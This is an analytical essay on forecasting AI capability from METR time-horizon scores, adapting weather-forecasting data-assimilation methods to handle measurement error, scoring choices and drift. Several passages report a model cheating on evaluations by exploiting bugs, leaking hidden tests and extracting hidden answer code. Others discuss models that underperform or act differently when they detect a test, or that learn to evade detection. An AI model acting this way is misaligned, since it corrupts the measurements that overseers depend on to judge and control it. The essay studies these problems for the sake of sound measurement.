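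These methods also depend on the forecast model. Janjić and colleagues note that if the model itself has errors, the standard diagnostics assign part of the forecast error to the observations. A forecaster using the wrong trend model for AI would therefore overestimate *R* and give too little weight to the readings that could show that the trend is wrong.

### Checks with 20 innovations

Weather centres can make these separations because they have so much data. A 12-hour assimilation window at ECMWF contains about 400 million observations, according to EUMeTrain's *Recent experiences with the IASI L2 data assimilation at ECMWF*. Steele and colleagues estimated error correlations from three months of data, with about 8,000 observations every 12 hours in the most common ocean conditions. They still used only nine categories of cloudiness, partly because finer categories would have left some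 with too few observations.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's public data covers 26 AI systems. Some of those results are needed to set the starting state, which leaves perhaps 20 innovations.

If the assumed errors are right and Gaussian, the sum of 20 squared normalised innovations follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. This sum falls between 9.6 and 34.2 in 95% of cases, so an average between 0.48 and 1.71 is consistent with the assumptions at the 95% level. The table applies this check to the worked example, keeping the forecast variance at 0.466 and the assumed *R* at 0.90, which give a gain of 0.34.

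| True R, relative to the assumed value | Right gain | Chance that the mistake passes, 20 innovations | Chance that it passes, 200 innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.67 | 52% | Below 0.1% |
| Half | 0.51 | 82% | 2% |
| Double | 0.21 | 58% | 0.1% |
| Four times | 0.11 | 7% | Below 0.1% |

A forecaster with 20 innovations would probably notice an *R* that was four times too small, but would miss one that was half or double the true value more than half the time. An *R* four times too large would also go unnoticed about half the time. These figures assume that the forecast variance is right, and an error there could hide an even larger mistake in *R*.

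The other checks are similarly weak. The average innovation could reach 0.51 doublings, a factor of 1.4 in the horizon, without differing significantly from zero. The correlation between successive innovations would have to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so the swapped variances in the earlier example would usually pass this check. In a rank histogram with ten places, 4 of the 20 measurements should fall in the two outermost places, and even 7 would not be clear evidence that the spread is too narrow.

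The forecaster also cannot check whether *R* changes with conditions, as ECMWF does for cloud. METR gives each AI system its own interval, and the intervals for the strongest systems are much wider. Splitting the data into ten weaker and ten stronger systems would widen the acceptable range for each group to between 0.32 and 2.05. With twenty innovations, the forecaster can therefore test whether METR's intervals are roughly the right size overall, but not whether a particular one is.

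### Scoring forecasts before using the observation

With so few readings, a forecaster can learn more by comparing specific settings than by testing one alone. For each setting, the forecaster records the predicted distribution of each reading before it arrives, then notes the probability density that distribution gave to the actual result. Multiplying these densities over all the readings gives the setting's score.

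The forecaster has to compute the score before the update, because the update pulls the estimate towards the reading. In the worked example, the forecast missed the Opus 4.6 reading by 0.81 doublings, but the revised estimate missed it by 0.53. With *R* set to zero, the revised estimate would have matched the reading exactly, however poor the reading was.

The score from a single reading is weak evidence about *R*. The Opus 4.6 reading was 1.1 times as probable with an *R* of 0.1 as with the more defensible 0.90. But if 0.90 is correct, 20 readings would typically favour it over 0.1 by about 200 to 1. Smaller mistakes are harder to detect. If the true *R* were double the assumed 0.90, 20 readings would typically favour the correct value by only about 5 to 1. A forecaster should therefore keep several plausible values of *R* and weight their forecasts by these scores, instead of selecting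 the value with the highest score.

The scores are a fair test only if the forecaster fixed the settings beforehand. Running the filter on old results is useful practice, but anyone who adjusts *R* until those forecasts look good needs new results to test it. Because METR later corrects measurements and changes tasks, the forecaster should also keep each measurement as first published, along with the forecast made for it.

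Scoring also works for readings beyond a test's range, which have no exact innovation. When METR reports a horizon of at least 16 hours, the score is the probability the forecast gave to a reading of 16 hours or more. With the forecast and measurement errors from the earlier saturation example, a forecast of 11.3 hours would score 0.33 and one of 64 hours would score 0.96. A forecast of 1,000 hours would score almost 1, so such readings can penalise only forecasts that are too low.

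## Whether the observation model for AI evaluations can be known

METR's three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 were about 11, 71 and more than 270 hours. They differ only because METR scored the model's attempts to cheat differently for each one. The 95% interval for the lowest estimate, 5 to 40 hours, excludes the other two. This interval accounts for chance in the results but not for the choice of scoring rule, so a filter that took its error variance from it would be overconfident.

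METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

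METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Scoring it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours but leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The right rule depends on the purpose of the forecast. Someone who wants to know how often the model will deliver acceptable work should count cheating as failure. For someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating, a cheating attempt is closer to a missing result, because it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task.

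### The worked forecast in June 2026

After the Claude Opus 4.6 reading, the filter in the worked example estimated a horizon of 8.3 hours and a growth rate of 0.184 doublings a month. Its forecast for the date of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, 4.6 months later, was 15 hours, with a variance of 0.56. The forecast leaves out METR's May reading for an early Claude Mythos Preview, which was beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. It also leaves out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were behind the frontier.

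The table shows the result of each scoring rule, first with the error variance of 0.90 used for Opus 4.6 and then with a variance calculated from METR's interval.

| Cheating attempts | Reading | Revised horizon, variance 0.90 | Revised doubling time, variance 0.90 | Revised horizon, METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 13 hours | 5.6 months | 13 hours |
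| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 27 hours | 4.8 months | 17 hours |
| Scored as successes | Over 270 hours, entered as 270 | 45 hours | 4.4 months | METR gave no interval |

If all three readings are given the same variance, the choice of scoring rule changes the revised horizon by a factor of 3.4. The three forecasts projected to November are 23, 51 and 91 hours, compared with the horizon of about 40 hours that METR reported that month. METR's interval for the middle reading is so wide that the reading barely changes the filter's estimate. Under the earlier rule for readings beyond a test's range, both higher readings would count as "at least 16 hours" and would give about 20 hours.

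The reading of 270 hours is 3.5 standard deviations above the forecast, so a check that rejects anything beyond three would discard it. METR similarly concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is probably right, but a forecaster can't count METR's conclusion as new evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to reach it.

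The effect of the scoring rule also varies between models. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours with cheating scored as failure and about 13 hours with it scored as success. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, released within about four months of each other, the horizon grew by one doubling under the strict rule and by more than four doublings under the lenient one. A forecaster who always uses the strict rule still depends on METR catching the same share of cheating each time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR review of tasks longer than eight hours, in which at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate.

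### The test set-up

An AI agent takes a test through a program that gives it instructions and tools and limits its computing. Changing this program can greatly change the score. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quotes ARC Prize's results for its reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard version of the program and 100% with a version adapted to OpenAI's models.

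On the earlier benchmark with a slope of 5, going from 70.3% to even 95% requires a gain of 0.42 units on Epoch's original capability scale, which is nine months of progress at the 0.55 units a year used earlier. A filter that received a standard score for one model and an adapted score for the next would add those nine months to the measured growth.

METR chooses an agent program for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. This is a sensible way to find out what each model can do. But if METR gets better at it over the years, or developers supply better programs, the measured growth in models' ability includes that improvement. The wording of a task also matters, as METR believes that instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

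The set-up does not always have a large effect. In January 2026, METR changed its testing software and its tasks at the same time. It attributed the resulting changes in horizons mainly to the tasks and to noise, and only slightly to the software.

### Training towards the test

*How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. Two more successes would raise the success rate on these tasks by 14 percentage points.

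A commenter replied that the evidence for exponential growth goes beyond those few tasks, since the trend goes back six years and appears in other datasets. In a comment on Transformer, a news site about AI, a critic of METR's method disputed the evidence from other datasets, saying that many of them use guessed human completion times and equally unrealistic tasks, and that the leading companies aggressively fine-tune their models for all of them.

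Practice on 14 tasks could not have produced the whole rise in time horizons from minutes to hours. But if developers trained harder for tests every year, scores would rise faster in all the datasets at once. Nobody in this exchange measured that effect. The closest thing to a measurement is that Opus 4.6's time horizon drops by 40% when METR's public tasks are excluded, but that result is ambiguous.

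### Models that behave differently when tested

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back on evaluations. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. A model that holds back will score below its real ability, while one that takes more care in a test than in ordinary use will score above its usual performance. A forecaster may therefore not even know whether a score is too high or too low.

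If a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour in the same way each time, repeating the test won't remove the resulting error. An absence of visible misbehaviour doesn't rule out this error either. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect more serious problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Newer models may also be better at recognising tests, which makes the error difficult for a filter to handle because its size could change along with the capability the filter estimates.

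### Missing results

METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff, prioritises evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI, and publishes a time horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon.

A gap in the readings does little harm if it is caused by a lack of time, because the filter runs its forecast further, but it biases the filter if it is caused by the result itself. Suppose the June forecast of 15 hours is correct but METR publishes only readings below 16 hours. With an error variance of 0.90, the average published reading would be 8 hours, and the filter would on average cut its estimate to 12 hours. METR avoided this in May by publishing the Mythos Preview result as a minimum. But the strongest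 models are the most likely to exceed the tasks' range or to have a result that depends on cheating, so a forecaster should check why a model has no reading before treating the gap as harmless.

### Tests and real work

The largest measured discrepancy is between benchmark tasks and the work people do at AI companies. Naam compared 80% horizons calculated from the Epoch index with those the companies observed, and found the 33-fold gap mentioned earlier for OpenAI and a 41-fold gap for Google. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the calculation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

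One of the three critics' objections Naam lists is that the Epoch index may not be the right basis for the comparison, and some evidence supports this. Metavert gives METR's 80% horizon for the early Mythos Preview, released in April, as 3.1 hours. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 8 hours by September, about a third of Naam's 26.7 hours. Much of the larger ratio may therefore come from the conversion between the index and the horizon. The statistical model matters too. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

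Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data Naam used. This could explain some of the ratio of 133, but not the ratio of 33, which compares estimates for the same models.

The third objection is that some of the work staff hand to AI may be impossible for anyone to do as specified, which would cap the success rate below 100%. Suppose 10% of tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model then has to succeed on 89% of the possible ones. With METR's formula and a slope of 0.6, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 3.2. If 15% are impossible, the factor is 10, and about 17.5% would be enough to produce the whole 33-fold gap. Impossible tasks would shorten a 50% horizon much less.

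The hours may not be comparable either. METR says its two-hour tasks would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so Naam's ratios do not contradict its view.

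For a forecaster who wants to track real work, this gap is a representation error, as with the barometer in the cyclone. A constant 33-fold gap would lower the level by five doublings without changing the growth rate. But Naam found that the gap widened between June and October. Training could widen the gap, because reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes in its report on an MIT Technology Review article. But the companies' data may also understate the models' improvement, because staff may give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate.

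### Why scores cannot separate growth from drift

Some of these errors can change over time, and a steadily changing bias, or *drift*, looks the same as growth. Write the score *y* at time *t*, measured in doublings, as

y = c + b + e

where *c* is capability, *b* is the bias of the test and *e* is a random error that averages zero. Suppose capability starts at c₀ and grows at a rate *g*, while the bias starts at b₀ and drifts at a rate *d*. Then

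y = (c₀ + b₀) + (g + d)t + e

The scores depend only on the two sums. Adding any number to *g* and subtracting it from *d* leaves every predicted score unchanged. The innovations also stay the same, so none of the checks that weather centres apply to them can detect the mistake. More frequent or more precise tests would improve the estimate of *g* + *d* but give no information about how to divide it between *g* and *d*.

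A filter will still produce a growth rate, because the forecaster has to supply a starting estimate for both rates. Let V_g and V_d be the variances of those estimates, with a starting growth rate of g₀ and an expected drift of zero. If unlimited data show that scores rise at a rate *s*, the revised growth rate is

g₀ + (s − g₀) × V_g/(V_g + V_d)

This is the usual rule for combining a forecast with a reading, with V_d in place of *R*. The remaining variance is V_gV_d/(V_g + V_d), and more testing does not reduce it.

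The table starts with a growth rate of 2.2 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the worked example. Scores then rise by 3.3 doublings a year, the rate in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Standard deviation assumed for the drift | Estimated growth | Standard deviation left after unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 doublings a year | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.19 |
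| 0.6 | 2.75 | 0.42 |

A forecaster who leaves drift out of the filter is assuming that it is zero, as in the first row. A drift of 0.2 doublings a year, which is plausible after the GPT-5.6 Sol result, would inflate measured horizons by 15% annually.

The choice matters for the claim that AI is speeding up its own development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that the only measurement METR could publish in support of its finding about Anthropic was the company's version of the Epoch index. Cotra calculates that for progress to double, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because growth in computing power also contributes. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, research labour would have to increase by the square of that, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate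 to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

If a quarter of the new pace is drift in the index, true progress is only 1.5 times as fast as before. By the same reasoning, algorithms would then have to improve 1.75 to 2 times as fast, which takes about 3 to 4 times the labour. A modest drift therefore halves the estimated effect of AI on research. Cotra also has evidence that doesn't depend on benchmark scores. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, though these estimates have their own biases.

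Even without drift, the data are consistent with more than one model of growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth models to METR's results and finds that they describe the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future. New results should make these four models easier to tell apart as their predictions separate. But new results can't distinguish two explanations that differ only in how they split the change in scores between growth and drift, because both always predict the same scores.

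### How much the scores still reveal

The argument above applies to biases that change. A constant bias cancels out of the growth rate, and errors in human completion times seem to be roughly constant. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, these errors could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 but doubling times by less than 10%. Including the uncertainty in human completion times widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%.

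ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. Suppose the people who timed the longer tasks took 20% less time than those who timed the 1-hour tasks would have, so a task that would have taken the slower group 10 hours is recorded as 8. When a model progresses from the 1-hour tasks to these longer ones, its time horizon has doubled 3.3 times, but the recorded times show only 3.0 doublings, so growth appears 10% slower than it was. Any error that depends on task length causes drift in this way, because models keep progressing to longer tasks. Cotra notes that the times for long tasks are more often guessed, so the problem may get worse as horizons grow. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check for this bias.

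METR has also considered models in which a task's difficulty for AI can differ from its human completion time. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR judges that these seem relatively unlikely to move the horizons outside their intervals, though it calls the question unclear. The later analysis by Nguyen and Fithian supports this for the strongest systems, whose curves hardly changed. However, the interval for a strong model can span a factor of ten, so a horizon could change substantially and still stay inside it.

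Different measures also partly agree. In the analysis by Ho and colleagues, the Epoch index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizon. The index uses no human completion times, so errors in those times can't explain the agreement. But a drift shared by both measures cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so their agreement shows only that they drift at similar rates, which could be zero. Both could drift upward if developers trained harder for tests in general, as the critic on Transformer suspects.

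A longer record also limits how much bias can distort the estimated growth rate. Suppose the bias can never exceed one doubling in either direction. It can then change the estimated average growth rate by at most 0.33 doublings a year over six years, but by up to 4 doublings a year over six months. If the bias is limited in this way, the long-run trend in capability is much better established than any recent acceleration.

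Some forecasts don't require separating g from d. To predict METR's next published horizon, a forecaster needs g + d, which the data provide, and must assume only that the drift will continue as before. The forecaster does have to separate g and d when predicting something outside the test, such as how much research AI can do.

### Larger errors or an explicit bias

The easiest remedy is to enter a larger *R*. This works for errors that are independent from one reading to the next, such as those from a lucky choice of tasks, but not for drift. A filter with a larger *R* adjusts more slowly, but if scores keep rising at g + d, its estimate of the growth rate still ends up at g + d. Its stated uncertainty also keeps falling, as if the errors were averaging out.

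An AI forecaster could instead add *b* and *d* to the state, as weather centres do with the biases of satellite instruments. For the June forecast and the 71-hour reading, allowing for a test bias with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 lowers the gain for the horizon from 0.38 to 0.23, and the revised horizon from 27 hours to 21. The filter assigns 0.9 doublings of the innovation to the bias.

This represents uncertainty more accurately than a larger *R*, because the uncertainty about drift stays in the forecast instead of averaging away. But the split between capability and bias comes from the variances the forecaster entered. Weather centres can correct that split with anchor observations, such as those from balloons, but AI has no measurement of comparable quality. Data on real work inside companies might eventually serve as an anchor, if the companies regularly published the same measure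 and recorded how the work they gave to AI was changing.

### Rerunning old models and keeping tasks private

A forecaster can measure some kinds of drift directly. If an evaluator reruns an old model with new tasks or a new agent program, any change in its score must come from the test or from chance. METR did this in January 2026 for 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. If the difference between the two versions of a test varies by half a doubling from one model to another, 14 models give the average difference to within about 0.13 doublings. The forecaster can subtract that average from the new readings before passing them to the filter.

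METR did not rerun the other 19 models because some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the agent program, and others were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Rerunning therefore requires continued access to old models and a set-up that is fair to both old and new ones. It can't show whether new models have had more training for the tests. Keeping the same tasks for years makes that problem worse because the tasks have more time to leak, and they eventually saturate.

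Private tasks reduce the risk of leaks, and METR runs them only through services that keep none of the data. About 85% of its tasks are already private, so it could publish a second horizon for every model based on those alone. A growing gap between the two horizons would be a warning, but it is evidence of leaked tasks only if the public and private tasks are otherwise alike. For Opus 4.6, a real improvement in research engineering could also have caused the gap. A developer can also train on the same type of problem without seeing the private tasks. Both horizons then rise together, although some of the rise is real if the training also makes the model better at real work.

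### Carrying several scorings through the filter

When the result depends on a scoring rule, the forecaster can run the filter once for each rule and publish all the forecasts. Combining them requires a weight for each rule. For example, the weights for GPT-5.6 Sol might be 70% for scoring cheating as failure, 20% for leaving it out and 10% for scoring it as success. With an error variance of 0.90 under each rule, the combined horizon would be 17 hours.

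The variance of that estimate is 0.72, up from 0.56 before the reading. Uncertainty within each forecast contributes 0.35, and disagreement between the forecasts contributes 0.37. The test therefore leaves the forecaster less certain than before, which can never happen in a standard Kalman filter. That seems right for this test, and METR also said that the cheating made it especially uncertain about the measurement.

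The weights are a judgement. The method also assumes that one of the rules is about right and that evaluators detect cheating equally well in every model. The forecaster has to apply each rule to the whole series, because switching from the strict rule to the lenient one partway through would add several doublings of apparent growth.

### Pretraining loss as a second instrument

An independent measurement could help separate growth from drift if its own bias were steady. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is measured before the training that turns the model into an assistant or agent, and it needs no human completion times, agent program or rules about cheating. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss on its own code in November 2026. METR used that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*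 to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that does not involve AI speeding up research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem, and two years of ordinary research took effect at about the same time, in a model from around March 2026 known as Spud. On this account, the company could then use computing power that it had been unable to exploit, and some of the fall in the loss was a backlog clearing. gw does not insist that this is true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. The loss may thus be an accurate reading of a one-off jump, and the filter would still have to decide whether to revise the level or the growth rate.

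Using the loss also requires an observation operator that converts it into capability. A forecaster could estimate the operator by comparing past losses with past test scores, but if those scores were drifting, the conversion would include the drift. The forecaster could still look for changes in the drift. Suppose that scores used to rise by 2 doublings a year while the loss fell by 1 unit a year, and that they now rise by 4 while it falls by 1.5. If the conversion has stayed the same, the loss implies growth of 3 doublings a year. The extra doubling in the scores could be new drift, but it could equally come from better training after pretraining, which this loss does not measure.

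Published figures so far suggest that the conversion from loss to capability is not constant. If it were, a sevenfold speed-up in the loss would imply a sevenfold speed-up in capability, but METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times at Anthropic. The two figures describe different companies, so the comparison is rough. A better one would need losses and test scores for the same models, on text that none of them had seen in training.
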